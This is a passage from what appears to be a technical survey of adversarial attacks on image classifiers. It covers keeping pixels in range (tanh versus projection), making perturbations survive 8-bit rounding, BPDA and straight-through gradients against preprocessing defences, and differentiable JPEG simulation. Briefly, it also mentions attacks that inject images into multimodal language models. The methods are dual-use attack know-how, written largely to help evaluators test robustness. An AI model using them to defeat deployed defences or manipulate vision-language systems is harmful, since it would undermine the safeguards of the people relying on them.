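Plain gradient descent applies this factor twice. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by it to get the gradient with respect to w, and the resulting step in w is multiplied by it again when converted to a change in x. The table shows how far a pixel moves relative to one at mid-grey, given the same derivative of the loss with respect to x. A dark pixel moves as far as a bright one at the same distance from mid-grey.

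| x | w | dx/dw | Movement, plain gradient descent | Movement, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 13% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 0.02 | 0.16% | 4% |
| 254/255 | 2.77 | 0.008 | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adam does better because it scales each coordinate separately. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so a constant factor of 0.02 in the gradient cancels. This removes one of the two factors, but the other remains because a step of a given size in w still moves a bright pixel less than a grey one. Adam cannot help when the gradient is exactly zero, which happens in single precision once w passes about 9 and tanh w rounds to 1. The pixel is then stuck, as it would be after overshooting a clip.

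Other curves would also keep x in range. *Daedalus* (2019), an attack on object detectors, uses tanh rather than the sigmoid or arctan because it generally gives larger gradients. Its gradients differ from the sigmoid's only in scale, since ½(tanh w + 1) equals the sigmoid of 2w, and a different step size makes up for this. Tanh does have a real advantage over arctan. At x = 0.99, its slope is about 0.02, while an arctan curve stretched to the same range has a slope of about 0.0003.

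### Pure black and pure white

An attack normally starts from the original image, so it needs the value of w that corresponds to each pixel. This means solving tanh w = 1 for a pure white pixel and tanh w = −1 for a pure black one, and neither equation has a finite solution. Such pixels are common; most of an MNIST image, for example, is pure black background.

Carlini and Wagner avoid the division by zero by scaling with slightly more than ½. *ManiGen* (2020) multiplies by 0.99999 before taking the inverse. Both make w finite, but the size of the adjustment affects how many steps the attack needs to change a pixel. With 0.99999, a white pixel starts at w = 6.1, where the slope is about 0.00001. Darkening it by one grey level requires lowering w to 2.77, which takes about 330 steps if Adam moves w by 0.01 per step. A 100-step attack would leave the pixel white, even though its gradient would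 be non-zero throughout.

With a wider margin, where the curve extends half a grey level beyond black and white, a white pixel starts at w = 3.1 and the same change takes only about 55 steps. Intermediate values can then lie up to half a grey level outside the range, but the attack removes this excess when it rounds the finished image.

### Adding the perturbation limit

Projection enforces the perturbation limit ε and the 0 to 1 range together, with two nested clips:

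clip(x + clip(x′ − x, −ε, ε), 0, 1)

The inner clip limits how far x′ can be from x, and the outer clip keeps x′ between 0 and 1. Applying the outer clip second doesn't break the distance limit. The original x is already between 0 and 1, so moving x′ back into that range only brings it closer to x.

The obvious change of variables is x′ = x + ε · tanh(z), which keeps every change within ε. But a pixel at 251 with ε = 8 grey levels can then reach almost 259, above the maximum of 255, so the attack still has to clip values to the valid range, and the clip function is flat outside that range. Roith and colleagues use a separate clip in this way to keep pixel values between 0 and 1.

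Liu and Lyu (2024), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup*, satisfy both limits at once. They work out the interval that each pixel may use and map tanh onto it:

lower = −min(x, ε), upper = min(1 − x, ε)

x′ = x + lower + (upper − lower) · ½(tanh w + 1)

With ε = 8, in grey levels:

| Original value | Allowed interval | Value at w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 112 to 128 | 120 |
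| 251 | 243 to 255 | 249 |
| 255 | 247 to 255 | 251 |
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 4 |

As the last column shows, a white pixel at w = 0 is in the middle of its interval, where the slope is steepest. An attack that starts there therefore doesn't need the inverse of tanh and has no trouble with black or white pixels. The attack no longer starts from the original image, but this doesn't matter under a fixed ε, and PGD also starts from a random point. Liu and Lyu draw the starting w at random around 0.

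The flat parts of the curve are now at the ends of each interval, where the attack often needs to move pixels, as in the linear model behind the gradient sign method. Projection can place a pixel exactly at an end, but tanh only approaches it. If the pixel can change by ε in both directions without leaving the valid range, w must reach 1.83 for a change of 95% of ε and 2.65 for 99%.

Step sizes therefore don't carry over from PGD. Liu and Lyu compared their attack with others that took ten steps of 0.007, which adds up to the limit of ε = 0.07. The same steps in w, starting from 0, would move a pixel by only 7% of ε. Liu and Lyu used a step size of 1.0 with Adam-style scaling, and found that smaller values weakened the attack while larger ones brought no clear gain. An evaluator who switches an attack to tanh without changing the step size could easily mistake the attack's weakness for the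 model's robustness.

The attack transferred to other models much better than the alternatives, but it also mixed regions of transformed images, so the gain is poor evidence that tanh itself helped.

### How the three methods compared in 2016

Carlini and Wagner tested the three methods on 1,000 MNIST instances. For each instance they tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 steps of Adam for each. These are the mean distortions with the best-performing loss, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes on the 0 to 1 scale:

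| Target class | Change of variables | Clipping in the objective | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest wrong class | 1.94 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| Random wrong class | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Hardest wrong class | 6.03 | 7.50 | 5.89 |

All three methods found an adversarial example every time, so they are compared by the size of the change each needed. For a random target class, clipping in the objective needed a change about 20% larger than projection did. Projection needed a slightly smaller change than tanh, but the two were within 2% of each other. The interference with momentum that Carlini and Wagner warned about did not visibly worsen the results, even though Adam uses momentum. Perhaps a few wasted steps matter little out of 10,000. The experiment is weaker evidence about a 20-step attack, where six lost steps would be 30% of the total.

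With weaker losses, the gap between the methods was much larger and didn't favour tanh. For one loss computed from the softmax probabilities instead of the logits, attacks aimed at a random target class succeeded 44% of the time with tanh, 63% with clipping and 74% with projection. Carlini and Wagner don't explain this difference. It may arise because a confident model's probabilities already give tiny gradients, and the slope of tanh on a mostly black picture makes them even smaller.

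Even so, Carlini and Wagner chose tanh for their main attack, which became one of the standard attacks. Their own figures don't show that tanh is generally stronger. Roith and colleagues also saw only minor differences between projection and tanh under a per-pixel limit, though their attacks were gradient-free.

### What attacks use now

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. An attack's optimality score is 100% if it always found a change as small as the smallest that any attack found. Under a per-pixel limit on CIFAR-10, two forms of APGD, both of which use projection, scored highest, with 97.6% and 97.5%.

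The Carlini–Wagner attack for the same limit scored 62.5%, among the lowest. This isn't a fair test of tanh, because the attack also differs from APGD in its loss, its step rule and its search for c, and it was designed for far more than 2,000 passes. The leading attacks all normalised the gradient, so that its size didn't determine the step, and most of them reduced the step size as they went. Few used Adam or momentum.

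Attacks that look for the smallest change don't need tanh either. The attack in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) keeps pixels in range with a simple projection, and it scored 92.5% on ImageNet when the size of the change was measured by the L1 norm.

Papers from 2026 use both methods. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), on software that reads text from images, applies the two nested clips after each Adam step. *ARMOR* (2026) uses projection to add a limit ε to the Carlini–Wagner objective, which has none of its own. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) combines both methods to attack models that answer questions about pictures. It first runs 2,000 steps of Adam to build an image from scratch as x = 0.5 + γ · tanh(z), which keeps the pixels valid as long as γ is at most 0.5. A second network turns that image into a faint pattern, and the attack adds the pattern to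 a photograph, using nested clips to keep the change within ε = 16 grey levels.

The choice of library can matter far more than the choice between projection and tanh. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that one attack's optimality on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. The earlier AttackBench paper traced this gap to a default setting. The weaker version restarted from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller changes.

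### Choosing a method

For a fixed ε, the best choice is projection with sign steps, as in PGD or APGD. It lets pixels reach the limits exactly, works on black and white pixels, and has produced the best results. An attack that uses momentum should compute it from the projected moves, or set a pixel's velocity to zero whenever the projection stops that pixel.

Tanh makes sense when the optimiser cannot project between steps, as with many ready-made packages, or when the attack builds an image from scratch and so has no starting image with pixels near black or white. If the attack also has an ε limit, it should map tanh onto each pixel's own allowed interval, start with w near 0 and use a newly chosen step size. For a smallest-change attack with Adam, the 2016 figures give no reason to prefer either method, so it is worth testing both on a few dozen images and keeping the one that finds smaller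 changes.

An attack should never rely on clipping in the objective alone. If the model's own preprocessing clips its input, the attack should also project its stored pixel values into the valid range, so that none can drift into the region where clipping makes the gradient zero.

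## Making the attack survive rounding to 8-bit pixels

An attack that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 can still produce an image that common file formats can't store exactly. The optimiser works with decimals, so a pixel may end at 120.3 on the 0-to-255 scale, but JPEG, BMP and ordinary PNG files store whole numbers. The damage happens after the attack has finished, when software converts the decimals to integers. The model's gradient isn't the cause, as it is when a model rounds its own input.

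### Rounding to nearest and dropping the fraction

Rounding to the nearest integer changes a pixel value by at most half a grey level in either direction, while dropping the fraction can lower it by almost a full level. NumPy drops the fraction when it converts decimals to 8-bit integers, unless the programmer rounds first. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes dropping the fraction as the typical choice in the attack papers that quantised their results at all.

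For a pixel that was 120 in the original:

| Value after the attack | Stored value, rounding to nearest | Stored value, dropping the fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 120.3 | 120 | 120 |
| 120.6 | 121 | 120 |
| 119.7 | 120 | 119 |
| 119.4 | 119 | 119 |

The attack's four changes add up to zero, and they still do after rounding to the nearest integer. Dropping the fraction instead darkens the picture by half a level per pixel on average. Dropping it can also alter pixels that the attack never touched. For example, if normalising a value and undoing the normalisation turns 120 into 119.99999, the file will contain 119.

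### Rounding error and the size of the attack

If the fractions are spread evenly, the root-mean-square error of rounding to nearest is 1/√12, or about 0.29 grey levels. Carlini and Wagner report the average size of their smallest-change attack as an L2 distance, the root of the summed squared changes. Dividing by the square root of the number of colour values and multiplying by 255 gives the typical change per value in grey levels:

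| Images | Target class | L2 distance | Change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Easiest wrong class | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Random wrong class | 0.33 | 1.52 |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299 | Any wrong class | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299 | Random wrong class | 0.96 | 0.47 |

An ImageNet picture has 87 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so a similar total change is spread much more thinly. Plain rounding would erase most of the changes when they average 0.16 of a level. But Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it still worked as a valid integer image, so these attacks survived.

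Small changes can also fail because a smallest-change attack stops just after the model's answer flips, when the wrong class is barely ahead. Rounding shifts the scores slightly, and if the shift favours the correct class, the attack fails, even if nearly all of its change remains.

Attacks that use the full limit of 8/255 have neither problem. PGD pushes many pixel values to exactly 8 levels above or below the original, where rounding does nothing, and rounding moves the others by at most half a level. PGD also keeps raising the loss after the model misclassifies the image, which usually gives the wrong class a much higher score than the correct one.

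### How many attacks fail

Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, analysed 35 published methods and judged 29 of them to be affected. They then ran 20 public tools with default settings and compared success before and after conversion to integers. Fourteen tools lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half. These are some of the results on 100 ImageNet photographs:

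| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| BIM (PGD without the random start) | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS, smallest change | 100% | 77% |
| NES-PGD, gradient estimated from outputs | 100% | 53% |
| DeepFool, smallest change | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest L2 change | 100% | 10% |

The tools attacked different models, so the table doesn't rank them, but each row fairly compares the same images before and after rounding. BIM lost no successes because it changes pixels by whole grey levels. When Bu and colleagues ran BIM from another library, Foolbox, 90% of its successful images failed after rounding. By default, Foolbox searches between the original and the adversarial image for the point where the label flips, which turns BIM into an attack that seeks the smallest change.

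A fixed limit ε doesn't guarantee that an attack survives rounding either. At ε = 10 grey levels, rounding cut NES-PGD's success rate at reaching a chosen class from 100% to 47%. Its step size varies and can be as small as 0.013 of a grey level, and it probably stops as soon as it reaches the chosen class. With the step fixed at one grey level, it succeeded 74% of the time before rounding and 73% after, but the average number of model queries rose from about 16,000 to 215,000.

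Zhang and colleagues found that rounding reduced the Carlini–Wagner attack's success much less. With a single run of 100 steps, success fell from 97% to 87% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 97% on ImageNet, probably because such a short run leaves larger changes. The changes averaged about 0.9 grey levels per value on ImageNet, compared with about 0.3 calculated from the error that Bu and colleagues report. A better optimised attack makes smaller changes, so it can succeed less often once the image is saved to a file.

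Integer images can still be attacked. Carlini and Wagner could make an ImageNet classifier output any class they chose by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of one grey level.

### Greedy search after rounding

Carlini and Wagner's remedy is to round the image and then repair it:

1. Round every value to the nearest integer and run the model.
2. If the attack no longer works, look for the single value whose move to a neighbouring integer would help most.
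3. Make that change, run the model again, and repeat until the attack works.

Trying every option in step 2 would take two model runs for each colour value. The method instead uses the gradient at the rounded image to estimate, with little computation, which moves will help. Bu and colleagues note that this heavy use of gradients makes the method hard to add to gradient-free attacks.

Carlini and Wagner say that the search never failed for any of their attacks. Bu and colleagues tested it on MNIST with code from Carlini:

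| Search for the constant c | Success after plain rounding | Success after greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| 9 rounds, starting from 0.001 | 22.89% | 99.67% |
| 3 rounds, starting from 1 | 60% | 100% |

The repair increased the mean squared change by less than 1%. The attack had changed these digits by about 17 grey levels per value, far more than the rounding error, yet rounding still undid most of the attacks in the first row. This fits with the wrong class having only a small lead in score. More rounds of search for c bring the attack closer to the point where the label flips, which would also explain why fewer attacks survived in the first row than in the second.

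### Choosing up or down by the gradient

*DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient of the loss at the finished image to decide how to round each pixel value. It rounds the value up if the derivative is positive and down if the derivative is negative. For example, 120.2 becomes 121 when a brighter pixel raises the loss, whereas rounding to the nearest integer would give 120 regardless of the effect on the loss.

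If the attack still fails, a second stage estimates which pixels matter most. It adds up gradients along a straight line between the image and a copy with every value one level higher, then raises the best-scoring 20% of values by one level. It then repeats the process with a copy one level lower.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The differences were largest for the Carlini–Wagner attack, here against the Inception-v3 network:

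| Conversion to integers | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest integer | 24.08% | 24.59% |
| Drop the fraction | 88.64% | 82.00% |
| Always round up | 87.80% | 81.37% |
| Direction of the gradient | 99.16% | 96.32% |
| Gradient, then second stage | 99.26% | 97.59% |

Rounding to nearest did far worse than dropping the fraction, probably because most changes were smaller than half a level, so rounding restored the original pixels. Dropping the fraction erases the small upward changes but enlarges the downward ones, so that −0.1 becomes −1, and those pixels still move in the direction the attack computed. Always rounding up erases the small downward changes and enlarges the upward ones.

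Gradient-directed rounding is therefore partly an extra attack step, so its high success rates don't come only from preserving the original attack. It can move a value by almost a full level, so anyone reporting a smallest-change attack has to measure the distance again after rounding. It cannot exceed a per-pixel limit of a whole number of levels, because a value within, say, 8 levels of the original integer pixel value stays within 8 levels when rounded up or down. The second stage can exceed the limit, because the published algorithm only clips its result to the range 0 to 255.

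For PGD on the same CIFAR-100 network, all three simple rules gave about 98%, and the gradient raised this to 100%. In transfer attacks, where the images have to fool a different model, the method gained only about one percentage point on average.

### Staying on whole grey levels

An attack can avoid the final loss by rounding as it goes. Zhang and colleagues compared several schedules for their own smallest-change attack on ImageNet. Each version fooled the model every time, so the difference is in the average L2 distance after 100 steps:

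| When the attack rounds | L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | 1.43 |
| After every step | 0.32 |
| After every step, with adjusted step lengths | 0.28 |

Rounding after every step lets later steps correct the rounding errors. Like clipping after each step, it doesn't block the gradient. But rounding can undo steps that are too small. A step of 0.4 grey levels from an integer rounds back to that integer, so an attack that uses sign steps of that size would never move. The adjusted version prevents this by enforcing a minimum step length.

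Rounding is easier to handle when ε is fixed, because PGD never produces fractional pixel values if ε, the step size and any random start are all whole numbers of grey levels.

Bu and colleagues also built an attack that searches over integers without any gradient, using only the model's class probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Draw five random changes, with every value a whole number between −ε and ε.
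2. Rank them by how close each comes to fooling the model, and keep the best two as good examples.
3. Copy a good example and pick a few of its values at random. For each, narrow the allowed range to exclude the side where most of the worse examples lie, then draw a new integer.
4. Make three such copies, keep the best five changes overall, and repeat from step 2.

With ε = 10 grey levels on ImageNet, this attack succeeded 99% of the time when any wrong class counted as success, using about 4,700 queries on average. When the attack had to produce a chosen class, it succeeded 96% of the time and averaged about 12,700 queries. BIM, which uses the gradient, reached 100% and 99% on the same two tasks, so an evaluator who has the model's weights gains little from the gradient-free search.

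### Asking for a larger margin

The Carlini–Wagner loss has a setting, κ, for how far the target class must be ahead. With Z for the logits and t for the target class, it is

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z_t, −κ )

At κ = 0, the loss stops falling once the target class's logit equals the highest logit among the other classes. At κ = 5, it keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 higher, so a small shift from rounding no longer changes the predicted class. When Bu and colleagues raised κ on ImageNet, the success rate after rounding rose from 10% to 99%, while the typical change per pixel value doubled from about 0.3 to 0.6 grey levels.

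A larger margin only helps if the attack can reach it. For ZOO, a gradient-free relative of the Carlini–Wagner attack, raising the margin κ reduced success from 58% to zero even before rounding. Making the change larger may not help either. Bu and colleagues made DeepFool overshoot further, which nearly tripled its mean squared change, but success after rounding rose only from 23% to 24%.

*Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that saving an attack image as 8-bit integers and reloading it could disrupt the attack, so it adds noise during optimisation to counter this. Larger changes to an image can survive much coarser rounding. In examples from *Dithering Defense* (2026), reducing images to 20 levels per channel barely affected the attack, though that defence also spreads each pixel's rounding error over its neighbours, which saving a file doesn't do.

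### Saving, reloading and checking

Bu and colleagues recommend measuring success on integer images. In practice, the evaluator should:

1. Round the finished image by a stated rule, clip it to 0–255 and convert it to 8-bit integers.
2. Save it in a lossless format such as PNG. JPEG would add its own compression loss.
3. Reload the file with the same code as the real system, including any resizing.
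4. Subtract the original's stored integers and confirm that no difference exceeds the limit.
5. Run the complete model on the reloaded image and count the attack as successful only if the model still gets it wrong.

The subtraction in step 4 needs signed integers, because in unsigned 8-bit arithmetic 119 − 120 gives 255. The limit may also fall between two grey levels. The ε = 0.031 in the 2018 survey of defences equals 7.9 levels, so each stored pixel value may differ from the original by at most 7, since 8 would exceed the limit. With an L2 limit, the distance needs to be recalculated after rounding, because rounding error alone can push it over the limit.

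Evaluators should report the attack's success rate both before and after saving the images. If the rate is high before and low after, they should try the remedies above before concluding that the model is robust. Measuring only before saving can make the model look weaker than it is against an attacker who can only supply files.

The same check applies to tools that search for adversarial examples by exact mathematical methods. In Bu and colleagues' test, one such tool, MIPVerify, found adversarial examples for 42 of 100 MNIST digits, but none remained adversarial after conversion to integers. A proof that no decimal image within ε is adversarial also covers the integer images within ε, because they are a subset.

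## Replacing a non-differentiable step with a differentiable one

When a model rounds or compresses its own input, the attacker loses the gradient at that step, and changing the finished image cannot recover it. The attacker can instead run the step unchanged and use a substitute derivative for it when computing the gradient.

### The straight-through estimator

Many defences put a preprocessing step g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so that the whole model computes f(g(x)). The step might round pixels, compress the image or remove noise. By the chain rule, the gradient is the derivative of g at x times the gradient of f at g(x), and the first factor is zero or missing. But g(x) has to look much like x, or the classifier would fail on ordinary images. Athalye and colleagues therefore give g the derivative of the identity function, which is 1:

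∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), taken at u = g(x)

The straight-through estimator (STE) works for rounding because the output rises by one level for each level the input rises, so the average slope over several levels is 1.

Suppose a defence rounds pixels to eight evenly spaced levels, about 36 grey levels apart. A pixel at 120 is rounded to 109, and it will be rounded to 146 once it passes 127.5. If the gradient at the rounded image points towards a brighter pixel, PGD with steps of 2 moves the unrounded value to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The rounded value stays at 109 for three steps, then jumps to 146. With the true derivative of the rounding step, which is zero at 120, the pixel would not have moved.

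The attack has to compute the gradient at the preprocessed image. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked an ImageNet classifier protected by JPEG compression, using ten PGD steps and ε = 4 grey levels. When the attack ignored the compression, the classifier's accuracy was 65.7%. When the attack applied the compression in the forward pass and replaced it with the identity in the backward pass, accuracy fell to 18.7%.

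The code takes one line. Machine-learning frameworks have a stop-gradient operation, which passes a value on but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, use it like this:

x + stop-gradient(g(x) − x)

The value is g(x), because the two copies of x cancel, and the derivative is 1, because the bracket counts as a constant.

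### Backward pass differentiable approximation

In BPDA, the substitute for g can be any differentiable function h that behaves like g, not only the identity, and g can be anywhere in the model. When g is the first step, one iteration of the attack goes as follows.

Forward pass:

1. Compute u = g(x) with the real step.
2. Run the classifier on u and compute the loss.

Backward pass:

1. Backpropagate from the loss to u, which gives a gradient v.
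2. Backpropagate v through h, using the derivatives of h at x. If h is the identity, v passes through unchanged.
3. Move x by the attack's usual step and project it back inside the limits.

The function h never produces an image for the classifier. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because each update is slightly wrong. They add that BPDA can also replace a differentiable step if a substitute gives a more useful derivative.

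### The 2018 attack on input transformations

One of the nine defences in the 2018 survey, by Guo and colleagues, transformed images before classifying them. They tested five transformations: cropping and rescaling, reducing the bit depth (rounding pixel values more coarsely), JPEG compression, and two methods that rebuild parts of the picture. The strongest kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet in their evaluation.

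Athalye and colleagues replaced bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression with the identity function on the backward pass. Cropping and rescaling are differentiable but random, so the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. The two rebuilding methods are random and non-differentiable, so they required both averaging and BPDA. Against the strongest defence, the attack made the model assign every image to a chosen wrong class, reducing accuracy to 0%.

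The changes were small, with a root-mean-square of 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels, in the survey's results table. The text gives 0.05, which looks like a mistake. The survey has no separate figures for JPEG and bit-depth reduction, but Guo and colleagues had included both only as baselines for the two rebuilding methods.

### Smooth versions of rounding

Instead of the identity, an attacker can use a smooth curve that follows the staircase of the rounding function more closely. Three are common. Shin and Song introduced the cubic version in 2017 for simulating JPEG. Aneja, Markhasin and Nießner (2021), in *TAFIM*, use a sine version, which they credit to Korus and colleagues. *Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) uses a Fourier series, a sum of sine waves that gets closer to true rounding as the number of terms K grows. Here ⌊x⌉ is x rounded to the nearest integer:

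- Cubic: ⌊x⌉ + (x − ⌊x⌉)³, with derivative 3(x − ⌊x⌉)²
- Sine: x − sin(2πx)/2π, with derivative 1 − cos(2πx)
- Fourier: x − Σ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ sin(2πkx)/(kπ), with derivative 1 − 2 Σ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ cos(2πkx), summing over k = 1 to K

The derivatives depend only on how far x is from an integer:

| Distance from an integer | Identity | Cubic | Sine | Fourier, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.0075 | 0.05 | −1 |
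| 0.1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 21 |

The cubic and sine approximations of rounding have zero slope at the integers. If the model rounds to whole grey levels, every pixel of an unmodified 8-bit image sits on an integer, so the whole gradient is zero and an attack that starts from the original image never moves. A random start with fractional values avoids this. Using whole levels for both the random start and the steps helps an attack survive being saved to a file, but it keeps every pixel on an integer, so the identity is the better choice in that case.

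With coarser rounding, most stored pixel values fall between the levels, where the slope is nonzero. Pure black and pure white are exceptions because they are levels no matter how many evenly spaced levels there are.

If the model rounds each pixel separately and the forward pass uses real rounding, the choice between identity, cubic and sine makes no difference to PGD at non-integer pixel values. The backward pass multiplies each pixel's gradient by a positive slope, which leaves the sign unchanged, and PGD uses only the sign.

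The Fourier version is riskier because its slope can be negative, which reverses the gradient. With ten terms, this happens at a distance of 0.05 from an integer. With an odd number of terms, the slope at every integer is −1, so an attack starting from an unmodified 8-bit image would first move every pixel the wrong way. The sine version uses only the first Fourier term at half strength, the largest strength at which the slope never goes below zero.

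### Using the substitute in one pass or both

BPDA keeps the real step in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the substitute in both passes. This version failed completely against PixelDefend, a defence that moves an image towards what a generative model considers probable. It was also many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of threshold comparisons. Using the substitute in both passes means the attack optimises against a different model, so its result may not carry over to the real one.

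It can carry over, though, as it did when Carlini left the rounding out of both passes against the third version of Sabre.

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) built a defence that applies randomly chosen transformations to each image. They put smooth substitutes into the defence itself, so both passes used them and the attack had the exact gradient of the model under test. They recommend that such defences use only differentiable transformations, so that evaluations are reliable. Their results apply to the smooth defence, and anyone who deploys ordinary JPEG instead has to test again.

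For other evaluations, the forward pass should use the real step unless the substitute produces nearly the same output. Either way, the final image has to fool the model with the real step in place.

### Rounding and clipping inside JPEG

JPEG shows how much work a close substitute takes. The rounding of its frequency coefficients gave Fardin and colleagues their zero gradients, but Reich (2023), in *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models*, counts five places where JPEG rounds or clips:

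1. The encoder turns the quality setting q into a scale s, equal to 5000/q below 50 and 200 − 2q from 50 upwards, and drops the fraction.
2. It multiplies each entry of the standard quality table by s, adds 50, divides by 100 and drops the fraction again.
3. It clips each entry to the range from 1 to 255.
4. It divides each frequency coefficient by its table entry and rounds the result.
5. The decoder clips the finished picture to the range from 0 to 255.

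Only the last two lie on the path from the pixels to the loss, but the first three still affect the attack, because a simulation with the wrong table gives the classifier the wrong image. At quality 1, a standard table entry of 16 becomes 800, which JPEG clips to 255. A coefficient of 300 is then divided by 255 to give 1.18, which rounds to 1, and the decoder restores it as 255. Without the clipping, 300/800 rounds to 0 and the coefficient is lost.

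Shin and Song's simulation replaced the coefficient rounding with the cubic curve and left out the other four operations. *Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) added them. It used the cubic curve, shifted by half a unit, to approximate dropping fractions, and a soft clip whose slope outside the range is 0.001 instead of zero. A second version uses the real rounding and clipping in the forward pass and the slopes of these curves in the backward pass.

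Reich's thesis, which includes the same work, measures how closely each version matches a standard JPEG program on 14 test images. The unit is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), where 10 dB more means a tenth of the mean squared error:

| Version | Qualities 1–99 | Qualities 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and Song | 38.7 | 31.1 |
| With table entries clipped | 39.2 | 35.1 |
| With fractions dropped from scale and table | 41.1 | 36.0 |
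| With the output clipped | 42.6 | 38.3 |
| With real rounding and clipping forwards | 43.5 | 41.1 |

Reich and colleagues report a gain of 3.47 dB over the best earlier version, and 9.51 dB under strong compression. The 9.51 dB gain reduces the typical error from nearly 7 grey levels to about 2. An error of 7 levels is almost as large as the changes many attacks are allowed to make.

### How much the better simulation helps an attack

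Reich then attacked a standard ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50, on 5,000 photographs. The attack took ten gradient-sign steps through each simulation, and real JPEG compressed the finished image before the classifier saw it. These are the accuracies averaged over qualities from 1 to 99, with ε in grey levels:

| Simulation used for the gradient | ε = 3 | ε = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.8% | 66.8% |
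| Xing and colleagues, Fourier rounding | 43.4% | 39.6% |
| Xie and colleagues, tanh slope backwards only | 25.3% | 15.0% |
| Shin and Song, cubic | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| Reich, cubic in both passes | 14.4% | 6.5% |
| Reich, real rounding and clipping forwards | 15.0% | 7.2% |

Although the simulation was much more accurate, it improved the attack by less than one percentage point over Shin and Song's version. Using the substitute in both passes worked slightly better than using real rounding in the forward pass, the opposite of what Athalye and colleagues found. This fits with the substitute being so close to real JPEG that the mismatch hardly matters. In one-step attacks with ε = 9, the order reversed, again by a tiny margin.

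The shape of the rounding curve mattered far more. Reich kept everything else in the simulation fixed and swapped only the curve. At ε = 3, the cubic curve left 14.4% accuracy, a sigmoid 20.3%, a tanh curve 22.5%, a straight line with slope 0.1 between the jumps 25.7%, and the ten-term Fourier series 39.5%. Reich blames the ups and downs of the Fourier curve for its poor result. (The straight-line version is the faulty rounding function from Sabre with the sign corrected.)

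Slopes matter here, although they don't when a model rounds pixels directly, because JPEG rounds frequency coefficients. Each pixel's gradient is a weighted sum over the 64 coefficients in its block, and changing the weights can change its sign. For example, coefficients of 3 and 27 both round to zero if their table entries are 60, but the first must rise by 27 before its rounded value changes, and the second only by 3. The identity gives them equal weight, while the cubic curve gives them slopes of 0.0075 and 0.61, so the attack gives more weight to the coefficient that is closer to changing. This is probably why the cubic curve does better than a constant slope.

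The thesis also compares a constant slope of 1 with the cubic slope, using the real rounding in the forward pass for both. At ε = 3, it reports an accuracy of 25.3% for the constant slope and 7.2% for the cubic slope. The 7.2% appears to be a mistake, since elsewhere the thesis gives 7.2% for ε = 9 and 15.0% for ε = 3. The 25.3% is probably right, because it is close to the 25.7% for the straight line, whose constant slope gives the same gradient direction. If the correct figure for the cubic slope is 15.0%, its advantage is about 10 points instead of 18.

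### Unknown compression quality

A simulation at one quality setting prepares the image only for that setting, which is a problem when the attacker doesn't know which setting will be used. Aneja and colleagues, who protect face photographs against manipulation software, saw this in training and switched to drawing a new quality between 1 and 99 at every iteration. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) instead uses data to choose a quality setting that imitates a particular social network.

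Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025), in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, search for the quality. Their attack queries the target system once per image, then looks for the setting that works best in the simulation. They built it on the Carlini–Wagner attack and measured its success against real compression at three qualities:

| Attack | Quality 70 | Quality 80 | Quality 90 | Average distortion |
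|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 6.1% | 10.9% | 22.1% | 0.067 |
| With simulated JPEG at one fixed quality | 13.1% | 66.4% | 11.5% | 0.068 |
| With the search | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% | 0.121 |

The fixed setting was evidently at or near 80. At quality 90, using that simulation made the attack worse than using none, even though compression at 90 is milder. The search made the success rates more even, but the changes to the image were nearly twice as large. Soares de Souza and colleagues expect their search to need less computation than the older remedy of averaging the gradient over several qualities, but they had not yet compared the running times.

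Some attackers don't need a simulation. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) considers an attacker who adds the change after compression, so the compressed picture is the starting image and the classifier's own gradient is enough.

### Attacking through a printer and a camera

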